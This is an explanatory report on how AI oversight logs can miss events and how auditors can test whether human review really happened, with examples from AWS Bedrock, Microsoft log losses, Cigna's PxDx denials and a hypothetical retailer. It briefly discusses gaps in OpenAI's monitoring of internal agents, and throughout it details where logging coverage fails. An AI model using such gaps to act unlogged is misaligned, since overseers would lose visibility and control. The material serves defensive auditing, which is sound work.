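Some AI use, such as pasting a complaint into a personal chatbot account, never passes through the retailer's logging software. Approved systems have gaps too. Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud business AWS, gives customers access to models from several companies. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, Bedrock logs only calls to one endpoint (the address to which software sends its requests). It currently logs nothing at a second endpoint, which supports some of the same interfaces. The logging settings also apply to only one account and region. If the retailer's engineers moved the ranking software to the second endpoint, or to a region where nobody had enabled logging, the model would still return "low",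 but Bedrock would stop logging its calls.

Frontier laboratories have had gaps like this too. When the evaluation group METR began testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, the monitoring left out reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. The two organisations reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had since extended the monitoring to these runs.

### Entries without the text

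Bedrock's logging is off until the customer enables it. A retailer that enabled it after hearing about the charger could not recover Tuesday's prompt from the log.

By default, OpenTelemetry's conventions leave instructions, inputs and outputs out of the log, and developers have to opt in to record them. An entry for 09:10 would show that the software called a certain model, and perhaps how many tokens it used, but not the complaint or "low". The default is reasonable because prompts are often sensitive and take up a lot of storage, and the engineers who look after a service may have no good reason to read customers' letters. For production systems where this matters, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately and putting a reference to it in the log. A compliance officer who hears "we log every model call" should still ask to see an entry, because the statement can be true of a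 log that contains no prompts.

Public agent logs have the same gap. The code-hosting site GitHub offers Agentic Workflows, which start an AI agent on a schedule or when something happens in a project. *GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects the logs of these runs and includes excerpts from several. The logs can give the location and size of the prompt file, but the full prompt is missing in the published cases. The logs do include the agent's remarks about its task, but Khelifi and colleagues warn against treating them as a substitute for the prompt.

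Even with content capture switched on, logs can miss long texts and images. A Bedrock entry holds a prompt or output of up to 100 KB, roughly 16,000 words of English. Anything longer, and any image, goes into Amazon's file storage service, S3, and the entry contains only a reference to it. S3 is the only destination AWS supports for this data, so a retailer that sends its logs only to CloudWatch, the other log destination, would not have it. The charger complaint is far below the limit, but a photo of the scorched charger would be saved only if the retailer used S3 and had selected images as a type of data to log.

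Other tools shorten the text. OpenTelemetry allows them to truncate messages, and storage systems set their own limits. Which part is cut matters more than how much. Suppose the retailer's prompt starts with 3,000 words of standing instructions and the tool keeps the first 10,000 characters. Every entry will then contain the same instructions and no complaint. Logging the length and hash of the full text before shortening it would at least show a reader that something is missing.

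To save storage, engineers may also keep only a sample of log entries. A sample is enough to measure how fast a service responds, but a 10% sample would have a 90% chance of leaving out the charger complaint.

### Entries lost on the way to the store

Applications often use a separate program to deliver log entries, so that customers don't have to wait for the log and a fault in logging doesn't stop the service. But the service then shows no sign of the fault.

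Microsoft lost several weeks of customers' security logs in September 2024. According to the company's review, quoted in Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer’s security logs for a month*, engineers had changed the log collection service to fix an earlier problem, and the change caused the uploading part of a monitoring program to lock up. The rest of the program kept saving new entries to a local cache, and when the cache was full, it overwrote the oldest ones. A restart uploaded whatever the cache still held, but nobody could recover the overwritten entries. These logs recorded events such as sign-ins, not AI activity, but an AI log that relies on a separate delivery program could fail in the same way.

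The fault began late on 2 September, and Microsoft detected it on 5 September, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers' cloud security logs*. Two weeks later its engineers began restarting the program periodically, which only partly helped. Some services had gaps in their logs until 3 October. In a notice to customers quoted by Business Insider, Microsoft said the fault had not affected the uptime of any customer-facing service. People could sign in as usual, so they had no reason to report a problem.

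The retailer could avoid this by making its software wait for confirmation that each log entry has been saved. A logging fault would then halt the ranking of complaints, and staff would notice within minutes. That is probably too disruptive for thousands of complaints a day, but it would be a reasonable rule for promotions, where an hour's delay does no harm.

Logging an action only after it is confirmed can still leave a gap if the software crashes in between. Suppose the queue software moves the charger complaint to "urgent" and the application crashes before it logs the override. The complaint is in the right place, but the log doesn't show who moved it. If the override is logged first, a crash can leave an entry for a change that never took effect. Jarmak describes a way to expose both cases, in which the software records what it is about to do, with an ID, and then records the result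 under the same ID. An investigator can then find any intention without a result and check what happened.

### Entries that nobody can match or read

A complete set of entries is of little use if nobody can connect the output with the reviewer's action. Bedrock gives each call an ID and automatically records who or what made it. For the retailer, the caller would be the ranking software for every complaint. The complaint number appears only if the retailer's engineers send it with the call as an optional tag. Without the tag, an investigator would have to match the 11:10 override to the 09:10 call by the call's text, or by its time if the log has no text. OpenTelemetry's conversation ID field has the same weakness, because tools are required to fill it only if an ID is available.

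Solozobov calls the general difficulty the "Fragmented Trace Problem". Different programs run the model, apply business rules and monitor the servers. Each program keeps logs, but their entries for the same decision don't have to share a reference.

People also change outputs outside the program that produced them. Khelifi and colleagues describe a workflow in azure-dev, a Microsoft software project, that turns reviewers' recurring requests into proposed instructions for the project's coding assistant. In August 2026 it examined 49 pull requests (proposed code changes) and drafted new rules. The project's settings did not allow it to open a pull request, so it saved the draft elsewhere, and a maintainer refined the rules and merged them through a separate pull request. The log of that run cannot contain the maintainer's edits, because they were made later and in another place. All of this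 happened on GitHub, so the researchers could follow links from one record to the next. If the retailer's reviewer finishes a reply in a word processor, there may be no such link. The retailer could still compare the model's draft with the reply its mail server sent.

A change of format can make log entries seem to vanish. Version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's conventions renamed the provider field and replaced the separate event for each message with three combined fields, as Greptime explains. An auditor's old search for message events would find nothing logged after the upgrade.

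An upgrade can also fail to carry over old entries. In March 2026, Trend Micro released a new version of a tool that collects security logs, which used a different kind of storage and did not transfer existing data (Trend Micro, 2026). The company said this was deliberate because the product is for real-time alerts, not for keeping history. A customer using the tool as an archive would have needed to export the data before upgrading.

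### Expired entries

Logs also expire. GitHub deletes the logs of public workflows after at most 90 days and the basic records of runs after 400 days. Five months after a run, an investigator can still see that it took place and whether it succeeded, but not what the agent did. Khelifi and colleagues found 4.1 million run records reaching back to August 2025, but could look for logs only from the last 90 days.

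Short retention does the most damage when someone discovers another gap in the records late. *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) reports that some sign-in events failed to reach Defender for Cloud Apps, a Microsoft security product, from 17 February to 17 November 2025. Customers could fill the gap from the system that had produced the events, but Microsoft didn't disclose the fault until 16 March 2026. By then, a customer who kept the original sign-in logs for six months could recover only about two of the nine months.

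### Why an unchanged log can be incomplete

A hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before, cannot reveal an event that never reached the store. Suppose the override entry for the charger gets lost on the way. The next entry to arrive records the complaint's move to the urgent queue, and the software links it to the last entry it has, which records the reviewer opening the complaint. The chain passes every check because nobody has altered anything since the software wrote it. An auditor who reports that "the log is intact" has shown that the stored entries are unaltered, but needs separate evidence that every event was recorded.

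For the GitHub dataset, Khelifi and colleagues downloaded 1,633,215 log archives, checked that each file was sound and recorded its hash. Of these archives, 1,070,338 contained no files. A hash can prove that an empty archive is still empty, but not whether it should have contained files.

Most of these archives were probably empty for a harmless reason. In an early check of 2,900, the accompanying records listed only skipped jobs for 2,699, so there may have been nothing to log. The records for another 195 listed no jobs. Khelifi and colleagues could not explain every empty archive. Another 821,672 runs had no archive to download, perhaps because GitHub or a user had deleted it, access was restricted, or the run had not finished.

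A single empty field raises the same problem. If the reason for the charger override is blank, an investigator can't tell whether the reviewer was careless or the software was faulty. The retailer can reduce the ambiguity by storing an explicit value in place of a blank:

| What happened to the reason | Value to store |
|---|---|
| The reviewer left the box empty | "None given" |
| The reviewer agreed with the model, so no box appeared | "Not requested" |
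| The software failed to save the text and detected the failure | "Capture failed" |
| The retailer deleted the text on schedule | "Deleted", with the date |

A true blank then means that something went wrong without the software detecting it, which is worth investigating every time.

### Numbering and counting

Sequence numbers are the easiest way to find missing entries, and Solozobov's schema already requires them. The application has to assign each number when the event happens. If it sends entries 501, 502 and 503 and 502 is lost, the gap is visible in the store. Numbers that the store assigns as entries arrive will have no gaps, however many entries are missing.

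Numbering log entries at the source leaves two kinds of omission undetected. If the last entries before a crash are lost, no higher number arrives to reveal the gap, so the application should regularly report its latest number to another system. Events that engineers never wrote code to log don't get numbers at all.

The retailer needs a count from another source to find such events. The provider's bill is an obvious candidate, as long as the provider doesn't calculate it from the same log. In the 2024 incident, Microsoft also lost logs from a service that signs software, and under-billed customers as a result. A customer who compared the log with the bill might have found that they agreed, even though both were too low.

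Suppose the retailer collects these figures for the Tuesday of the charger complaint:

| Count | Source | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | E-mail system | 4,932 |
| Calls to the model | Provider's usage record | 5,000 |
| Outputs returned | Application's log | 4,800 |
| Rankings changed by a person | Queue software's own history | 325 |
| Overrides | Application's log | 310 |

The provider counted 200 more calls than the application logged. Staff matched the calls by ID and found that 120 of the missing ones fell between 14:02 and 14:26, when the program that delivers log entries restarted. Another 50 came from a different team, which was testing a tool for drafting replies and had no logging. The last 30 were repeat calls after time-outs, for which the application logged only the final answer.

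Excluding the other team's 50 calls and the 30 repeats, the model ranked 4,920 complaints. The log contains 4,800 of them, so its coverage was 97.6%. The e-mail system received 12 more complaints than the model ranked, perhaps because the software could not read those 12. They aren't gaps in the AI log, but somebody should check that a person has opened them.

The provider has no record of overrides, so staff use the queue's history instead, which shows 15 more changes than the log. Six fall within the same 24 minutes. Supervisors made the other nine in the queue's administration screen, where nobody had thought to add logging code. The log will keep missing changes like these nine every day until someone adds that code.

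Matching totals would not have proved that the log was complete. If the delivery program had also sent 200 entries twice after its restart, the log would have held 5,000 entries and the totals would have matched despite the missing calls. Sometimes staff have only totals to compare, for instance when the bill gives only tokens. If calls average 600 input tokens, a shortfall of 120,000 tokens in the log suggests that about 200 calls are missing, and staff can then look for them by hour or by application.

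### Test events and alarms

The retailer can test the log as it would a folder, by sending invented complaints through the system and looking for them there. AWS's instructions for setting up Bedrock's logging end with this kind of test, in which the user runs a sample prompt, checks the settings and then looks in the storage.

A short sample prompt tests very little, however. The retailer's test should include a long complaint with a photo, and a reviewer who overrides the ranking and gives a reason, because the log is most likely to miss these parts. The test also needs a label so that staff can leave it out of their counts and the safety team doesn't mistake it for a real complaint about a charger.

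A logging test that succeeds one month may fail the next. Researchers at Datadog Security Labs found that certain changes to AI agents in Microsoft's Copilot Studio did not produce the expected log entries. They reported four kinds of missing event, and later found that two were again not being logged consistently. The retailer should therefore repeat its tests on a schedule and after every update.

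Test events detect complete failures well but partial ones poorly. If the log loses 4% of its entries at random, 24 hourly tests that each check one entry have about a 38% chance of all succeeding.

The retailer also needs an alert for when logs stop arriving, and shouldn't rely on a supplier to send it. Microsoft told Cybersecurity Dive in 2024 that it had informed all affected customers, but security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of at least two companies that had lost logs and received no notice. Mitiga's *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security* (2024) advised customers to look for drops in their own log volumes. The advice is sound, although Mitiga sells log storage.

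The right threshold depends on the time of day. If the retailer receives 300 complaints an hour during the day, it can expect 50 in ten minutes, so ten minutes without an entry almost certainly means there is a fault. At night, with 12 complaints an hour, it can expect two in ten minutes. If complaints arrive independently of each other, there is about a 14% chance of receiving none in any ten minutes, so a ten-minute alarm would go off several times a night when nothing was wrong. An hour without an entry would be a better threshold at night.

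An alarm on the whole log can also miss the loss of one kind of entry. In January 2026 a background task that delivered Microsoft 365 data to the security company WatchGuard failed for more than two days. According to WatchGuard's *Managed Services Update on M365 Monitoring Interruption* (2026), Microsoft's built-in alerts continued, so an alarm set to go off only when all alerts stopped would have missed the failure. If an update to the retailer's review screen stopped overrides from reaching the log, the log would lose about 310 of its more than 20,000 daily entries. The total would hardly change, so overrides need their own alarm.

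## Can a record show that a person really reviewed the output?

A log can record every override without showing whether anyone read the outputs that went through unchanged. This question is central to a long dispute over the American health insurer Cigna. Its records named the doctor who had signed off on each decision, but outsiders also found reason in them to doubt that the doctors had reviewed anything.

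### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Cigna built a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check bills for inexpensive tests and treatments. Software compares the code for the procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. Cigna pays the claims that match and sends the rest to a medical director, a doctor it employs to review them. Although PxDx only applies fixed rules and is much older than today's language models, the medical director is in the same position as the retailer's reviewer, because software has already proposed an answer and a person has to confirm or reject it.

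In March 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month, which would take about 20 hours at that average speed.

The 20 hours is an estimate, because the average covers all the doctors and this one may have been slower or faster. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took ten seconds to "click and submit" 50 denials, and at that speed 60,000 would take three hours and 20 minutes. The average could also include a few careful reviews, though not many. If a doctor spent a full minute on one claim in every hundred, the other 99 would have to average about 0.6 seconds each.

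Cigna called ProPublica's report a gross mischaracterisation. In a reply on its website, it described PxDx as simple sorting technology that doesn't use algorithms or artificial intelligence and applies to about 50 procedures. It said that it pays 94% of these claims automatically and that medical directors review those with mismatched codes. Patients have already had the treatment, and their doctors can correct the code or appeal. According to *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* (Becker's Payer Issues), Cigna also said that physicians review claims individually and receive no more than 50 at a time. At 1.2 seconds each, a batch of 50 takes one minute, and Cigna's reply doesn't give its own figure for review time.

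The software has already established that two codes don't match. A doctor can probably confirm this at a glance, but a doctor who does nothing more adds only a signature. The medical file may show whether the patient needed the test, but former employees told ProPublica that the doctors did not open the files.

Cigna's records are good evidence that doctors signed off on the denials. They link each denial to a named doctor, and a monthly spreadsheet counted them. The records also contain evidence that the doctors did not really review the cases, because Cigna tracked how fast they worked. If it had kept only the signatures, an outsider would have seen 300,000 decisions approved by qualified doctors.

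### What the court has decided so far

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise, because the patients' own complaint described doctors using PxDx to deny claims.

In March 2025 the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. The judge found that Cigna's reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", was contrary to the plain language of the plan. The ruling means that pushing a button would not be enough under these plans. It does not establish that Cigna's doctors did only that, because at this stage of a lawsuit a judge assumes that the patients' allegations are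 true.

Three of the six patients could not pursue their legal claims about PxDx because of a missing record. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and there were no such letters for these three. The patients suspected that Cigna often hid its use of PxDx but had no evidence, so the judge accepted that the system had not handled their insurance claims. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes this as a wider problem for patients who sue insurers, because the company holds the records that would show whether an algorithm was involved.

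The case is still undecided. In August 2026 the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which reports that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. They proposed March 2027 for finishing their arguments about whether the case can proceed as a class action. An earlier order had set the trial for November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

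### Could the reviewer have intervened?

It is easier to establish whether a doctor could have stopped a denial than whether the doctor thought about it, but an ordinary log may not settle even the easier question. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, proposes a criterion for when a record can answer a yes-or-no question of fact. The record must contain the category of each event in the terms of the legal question, such as "protected data" or "person with authority to stop". It must also contain the relation on which the answer depends, for instance that one event came from another, or that a permission was valid at the time.

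A record answers a question if some procedure could work out the correct answer from its contents alone. No procedure can do this if two different situations would leave identical records but the answer is "yes" in one and "no" in the other.

Janssen applies this to the question "Was a human able to intervene?" Suppose the retailer's model also drafts replies to customers, and the software sends them at 17:00 unless somebody stops them. The log for one reply has only two entries, which show that a reviewer opened it at 16:58 and the software sent it at 17:00. The reviewer may have had permission to stop replies and two minutes in which to do it, or may have been a trainee whose account could only view them. The entries would be the same in either case, so they don't show whether a human was able to intervene.

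According to Janssen, the answer depends on whether a person had the authority to intervene and enough time to do so. The retailer would therefore have to log the reviewer's permissions at 16:58, whether the stop button was active, and when it became too late to recall the letter. It would also have to link these records to that letter. A general list of staff permissions that had since been updated would not show what the trainee could do that afternoon.

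Several contributors made a similar point in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a June 2026 discussion on a European Commission web forum. They considered a doctor who overrides an AI system's confident recommendation. Six months later, the hospital can probably show that the override happened, but it may not be able to show what was on the doctor's screen or whether the decision was still reversible. One contributor, Royce Priem, observed that these two facts are lost unless something captures them at that moment. The contributors were speaking for themselves, and the person who started the discussion was also promoting a record format for capturing such facts.

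Janssen's argument is convincing for the bare log it describes, which contains only actions, times and whether each action was permitted. How much it matters in practice depends on how many organisations have logs that bare, and Janssen acknowledges that the criterion may be trivial if existing records already contain the categories and relations. The retailer's log for the charger complaint falls between these two cases. It includes the reviewer's ID and shows that the override moved the complaint to another queue, so the reviewer evidently could intervene. The log contains no such proof for a complaint that the reviewer left at "low".

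Janssen plans to test the criterion by asking three panels of experts the same questions about the same cases. The first panel would see only the action log, the second would also see how the events were connected, and the third would see the legal categories as well. If the first panel did as well as the third, the criterion would be false or trivial for that setting. Janssen has published the plan but no results.

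Even a record that satisfies the criterion may be false or incomplete, and the reviewer may be incompetent. Janssen claims only that the two elements are necessary. A reviewer with full authority and two free minutes could still have spent the time on something else.

### Recording the exchange between person and system

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, proposes logging more of what happens between the reviewer and the system. It argues that logs usually concentrate on system events, such as inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors. Many serious failures, however, arise because people misunderstand who is responsible for what, or because nobody carries out the oversight they were assigned. The paper calls the missing information the "interaction-trace gap" and lists six items to record as a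 minimum. The examples below apply them to the retailer's promotion system.

| Item to record | Example from the promotion system |
|---|---|
| Transfers of authority | The system rejects low scores by itself; a manager decides about the rest |
| The system's declared and observed role | The manual calls the system advisory; managers follow it in 298 of 300 cases |
| Oversight checkpoints | A manager has to open the employee's file before deciding |
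| Repair episodes | A manager notices that the system has confused two employees and runs it again |
| Grounding signals (signs of a shared understanding) | The manager confirms which year's appraisals the score covers |
| Ownership of the final decision | The log names one manager, not the personnel department |

Comparing declared and observed roles is the most useful part of the record for an auditor. According to Cigna's plans, medical directors made the decisions, but the timing data suggested that the software did. Observed roles are partly a matter of interpretation, though. Managers who follow the promotion system in 298 of 300 cases may have let it decide for them, or may have checked its output and found it right each time they followed it.

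The paper demonstrates its schema on an invented hiring process and on *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice. An invented case can show which questions the extra fields would answer, but not whether busy managers would fill them in honestly. Software can capture only some of the fields automatically. The paper also interprets Article 12 of the AI Act as requiring more than ordinary logs for high-risk work of this kind. The article doesn't list specific items to log for most high-risk systems, although logs of remote biometric identification must name the people who verify a result.

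Commercial and technical proposals often require much less. *Traccia* (2026) describes a logging platform that records reviewers' approvals, identities and comments, and presents this as implementing the Act's human oversight requirement. Cigna's doctors would have met most of that standard with a click. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) rightly treats keeping a log and providing effective oversight as separate duties.

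Some logs don't identify the reviewer. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that set up Langfuse, an open-source logging tool, for its AI products. The log identified the customer organisation using the product but not the individual who checked the result. To record the individual, the company would have had to rebuild its login and logging systems and might have faced privacy objections. Without a reviewer's ID, or at least a stable pseudonym, an auditor can't calculate any of the usual signs of genuine review for a particular person.

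### How review time misleads

Screen time is only an upper limit on reading time, so it is better evidence that a review did not happen than that one did. At about 240 words a minute, a 400-word complaint takes 100 seconds to read, so a reviewer who approves it after four seconds has not read it all.

Short review times are not always a bad sign, though, because an experienced reviewer may need only the first line, "My parcel is two days late", to see that a complaint is not urgent. The retailer should therefore compare review times with the length and difficulty of the complaints. A reviewer who takes four seconds over every complaint probably isn't reading them, but one who takes four seconds over short complaints and two minutes over long ones probably is.

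The figure also becomes less useful once reviewers know that managers use it. Rucker and Armstrong (2024) reported in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her…* that Cigna tracked its doctors' minutes, and that a former medical director said managers told her to work faster. A minimum time would not help much, because a reviewer can open a complaint, wait 30 seconds and approve it without reading it.

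### How the override rate misleads

A low override rate can result from a good model or an inattentive reviewer. The rate depends on how often the model is wrong, how many of its mistakes the reviewer catches, and how many correct outputs the reviewer changes by mistake. An auditor can't work out these three figures from the rate alone. In this example, three teams each review 1,000 complaints and override the model on 20.

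| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rankings by the model | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong rankings corrected | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Correct rankings changed by mistake | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Overrides in the log | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong rankings after review | 0 | 80 | 40 |

Three teams could all have an override rate of 2% even if Team A caught every mistake, Team B missed four out of five, and Team C doubled the number of wrong rankings. The last case could really happen. Gaube and colleagues cite experiments in which human overseers failed to notice inaccurate outputs, and others in which they introduced inaccuracies and biases themselves.

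A sudden change in the override rate is more informative than its level. If overrides fall from 6% to 1% in a week when the model, its instructions and the mix of complaints have stayed the same, the reviewers have probably changed how they work. A supervisor should then look at the cases.

The number of successful appeals has the same weakness. ProPublica found a document in which Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If appeals are that rare, most wrong denials will never appear in the appeal figures. The retailer's customers are even less likely to challenge a ranking, because they don't know their complaints are ranked.

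### What written reasons and agreement reveal

Studies of hospital software have found that the reasons users are required to enter are often empty or meaningless. Even a fluent reason may not show that anyone reviewed the output, because a reviewer can copy the model's explanation or ask a chatbot to write one without opening the complaint.

An auditor should look for details that the reviewer could not have taken from the model's output. The charger reviewer wrote "Another of these last month, I think." The model returned only the word "low", so the remark must have come from the complaint and the reviewer's memory. It is better evidence of thought than a long paragraph about the importance of customer safety. The absence of such details is weaker evidence that the reviewer didn't think, because a careful reviewer in a hurry may write just "fire risk".

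Auditors also compare reviewers with each other, but two reviewers can agree often without reading anything. Suppose each clicks "approve" on a random 95% of the same complaints and rejects the rest. On average, they will both approve 90.25% and both reject 0.25%, so they will agree on 90.5%. The auditor therefore has to compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, does this, and it would be about zero for these two reviewers.

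Disagreement can mislead as well. Two attentive people may disagree about whether a cracked kettle is urgent because the retailer has never defined "urgent". If they disagree mostly about borderline complaints like this one, the retailer needs clearer instructions, but if they disagree about burning chargers, at least one of them is not reading the complaints.

Comparing each reviewer's override rate with their colleagues' also helps, provided that software assigns the complaints at random. If colleagues override 5% of the time, a reviewer with the same underlying rate has only about a 0.6% chance of overriding none out of 100. Without random assignment, a reviewer with no overrides may have received easier complaints. The comparison also won't reveal inattention if everyone on the team is equally inattentive.

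### Planting errors

All these signals are ambiguous because nobody knows the right answers. An organisation can remove much of the ambiguity by giving reviewers outputs that it knows to be wrong, as in the "mystery shopping" that the ICO suggests.

The retailer could take 50 old complaints and have two experienced employees agree on the correct ranking for each. Software would then return the complaints to the ordinary queue, each with a new name, a new date and a wrong ranking. The customers' problems were settled long ago, so nobody would be harmed if a reviewer missed a wrong ranking. A hidden label would keep the test complaints out of the retailer's statistics and stop the safety team from investigating a charger it already dealt with last year.

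Suppose the reviewers correct 35 of the 50 planted errors. Their detection rate in the test is 70%, but another 50 complaints would probably have given a slightly different result. The Wilson method, a standard way of calculating the uncertainty of a percentage, gives a 95% interval of about 56% to 81%. The calculation has three steps, with n = 50, p = 0.70 and z = 1.96:

- The centre of the interval is (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) = 0.738 / 1.077 = 0.686.
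- Half its width is z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n) = 0.133 / 1.077 = 0.123.
- The interval therefore runs from 0.686 − 0.123 = 0.56 to 0.686 + 0.123 = 0.81.

With 50 complaints, the retailer can rule out that its reviewers catch nearly everything, but it can't tell a rate of 60% from one of 80%. If it planted 200 errors and reviewers caught 140, the rate would again be 70%, with a narrower interval of about 63% to 76%. The method also assumes that the results are independent, so the true uncertainty is larger if one tired reviewer handled half of the test complaints.

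The detection rate makes the override rate much easier to interpret. Suppose the reviewers correctly overrode 140 real rankings in the same month. If they catch 70% of the model's mistakes, the model made about 200 and they missed about 60. At the two ends of the interval, they would have missed about 33 or 109. This estimate is rough, but the override log alone could not provide one.

The test depends on the planted errors being as hard to spot as real ones. A house fire ranked "low" is easy to notice, so a test full of such cases would overstate how many real errors reviewers catch. The retailer should base its planted errors on mistakes the model has actually made, including subtle ones. Even then, the test will probably overstate the detection rate somewhat, because it draws only on mistakes that somebody noticed.

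The proportion of planted errors matters too. If every fifth complaint contains one, reviewers will soon expect them and read more carefully than usual. A few a day among several thousand complaints would disturb the work less. The retailer should tell reviewers that it runs such tests, but not when, since secret tests could look like a trap and damage their trust.

A reviewer who raised every complaint to "urgent" would catch every dangerous complaint that had been ranked too low. The test therefore also needs old complaints with correct rankings, to show how often reviewers change those rankings.

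A reviewer may miss an error without being at fault. According to Gaube and colleagues, detection depends on whether the error is noticeable, whether the overseer can recognise it, and whether the available interventions work. If the review screen didn't show an important photo for most of the 15 missed complaints, the retailer has to fix the screen. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control" when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

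### Asking for the reviewer's judgement first

Planted errors measure a team's performance, usually over several weeks. The software can record independent judgement in a single case by hiding the model's answer until the reviewer has entered their own.

DocuEval, a tool for assessing documents such as grant proposals and research papers, requires reviewers to finish their own evaluation before they see the AI's (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025, *DOCUEVAL*). It then displays both side by side, highlighting the differences and showing the evidence for each of the AI's judgements. Reviewers can mark faulty reasoning, and the tool logs their comments. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated it by simulating the review of one research paper, but they did not test whether reviewers catch more errors with it.

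For the charger complaint, the log would contain the reviewer's own ranking ("urgent"), when the software revealed the model's ranking ("low"), and the final decision. An auditor could then see that the reviewer had formed an opinion without the model and kept it.

Over many cases, the log would also show how readily reviewers abandon their own ranking for the model's. Suppose a reviewer's first ranking differs from the model's in 12 out of 100 complaints, and the reviewer then adopts the model's ranking in nine of them. In an ordinary log, those nine would look like simple approvals. The reviewer may have noticed something in the model's output that they had overlooked, or may have deferred to it for no good reason. Somebody else has to read the nine complaints to find out, but nine is a manageable number.

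Reviewers can defeat the procedure by entering "normal" every time to get to the model's answer quickly. An auditor would notice this if the first rankings hardly vary. A less obvious problem is that the retailer's software sorts complaints into queues, so anyone who opens a complaint from the low-priority queue already knows the model's ranking. For this check, the software would have to present complaints from all the queues in random order.

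### Adding a second reviewer

A second person can review the same complaint, ideally without seeing the model's ranking or the first reviewer's decision. The retailer would do this for a random sample that includes approvals, because an error the first reviewer missed would be recorded as an approval.

Two reviewers catch more errors than one, but often fewer than they would if their misses were independent, because an error that is hard for one person is usually hard for another. If each independently catches 70% of errors, both will miss 30% of 30%, or 9%. Now suppose 60 out of 100 errors are so obvious that every reviewer catches them, and each reviewer has an independent 25% chance of catching any of the other 40. Each person still catches 70 on average, but both will miss 75% of 75% of the 40 hard ones, an average of 22.5 errors out of 100.

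Reviewers in the same organisation may also share an assumption. One of the PxDx denials concerned a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The patient, himself a physician, appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test had confirmed that he was deficient. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the medical file and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The second Cigna doctor's signature added little in this case, though one case can't show how often Cigna's reviewers were wrong.

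## What does a governance dashboard show, and what can it hide?

Some problems do not appear in any single case file, even a complete one. A manager who reads the charger file learns that a reviewer corrected one ranking, but not whether such corrections have become more common or how many complaints remain unopened. A governance dashboard can help with both because software computes its figures from many oversight records.

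### How a figure is made

Most dashboard figures are fractions, so somebody has to decide which records to count, what total to divide them by, and which period to cover. On the Tuesday of the charger complaint, the retailer's log contained 4,800 outputs and 310 overrides. Suppose reviewers had checked 3,100 of the outputs by the evening. The override rate is 6.5% if the retailer divides by all outputs, and 10% if it divides by the reviewed ones. The 10% is a better guide to how often reviewers disagree with the model. The 6.5% also depends on how many outputs they reviewed, so it would fall if half the team were ill.

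The reporting period causes trouble because a reviewer may not override Tuesday's ranking of a complaint until Thursday. If the dashboard counts overrides under the date of the output, the most recent days will look better than they turn out to be, because some of their overrides haven't happened yet.

The EDPS suggests setting indicators for oversight, such as the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides, and reporting them to management. Each of these common figures can inform a different decision:

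| Figure | Calculation | Decision it can inform |
|---|---|---|
| Systems registered | AI systems in the inventory, divided by all those that a search of contracts and software finds | Where to look for unrecorded uses of AI |
| Outputs reviewed | Outputs a person acted on, divided by all outputs | Whether to add reviewers or use the model less |
| Override rate | Overrides, divided by reviewed outputs | Whether to examine the model and its instructions |
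| Error detection rate | Planted errors that reviewers corrected, divided by all planted errors | Whether to change the training or the review screen |
| Overdue reviews | Outputs still waiting after the deadline, and the age of the oldest | Which queue needs staff today |
| Incidents | Confirmed harms and near misses per 10,000 outputs | Whether to suspend the system |

In their 2011 guidance, in the copy published by the FDIC (2024), American bank regulators said that a high override rate is often a sign that a model needs revision. They also asked banks to track whether overrides improve the results, which the rate alone can't show. In April 2026, the regulators replaced this guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which doesn't mention overrides and excludes generative AI. The older advice still makes sense for the retailer.

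### Trends, outliers and backlogs

Suppose reviewers normally override about 300 rankings a day, changing four of them from "low" to "urgent". After Friday's change to the model's instructions, the total rises to 310, but 14 of those now go from "low" to "urgent". A manager who sees only the total will think it was an ordinary day. A separate line for the most serious corrections could have led somebody to check the new instructions on Monday, the day before the charger complaint arrived.

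A dashboard can also identify reviewers whose decisions differ from their colleagues'. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) employs judges who decide disputed claims for disability benefits. Its inspector general followed up on 24 judges from an earlier report on the highest and lowest shares of claims granted (SSA OIG's *ALJs from Our February 2012 Report*). An extreme share is a good reason to read a judge's cases, but it doesn't show that the decisions were wrong. The agency also publishes the number of cases each judge completes (SSA's *ALJ Disposition Data FY 2025*). A judge who also manages an office will look slow in these counts because, as the agency warns, they ignore how much time each judge had for deciding cases.

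Some outliers are due to chance. A reviewer who normally overrides 5% of rankings will rarely override none out of 100, but if the retailer has 40 such reviewers, there is about a 21% chance that at least one of them will. A manager who looks only at the bottom of the list could easily accuse someone who was paying attention.

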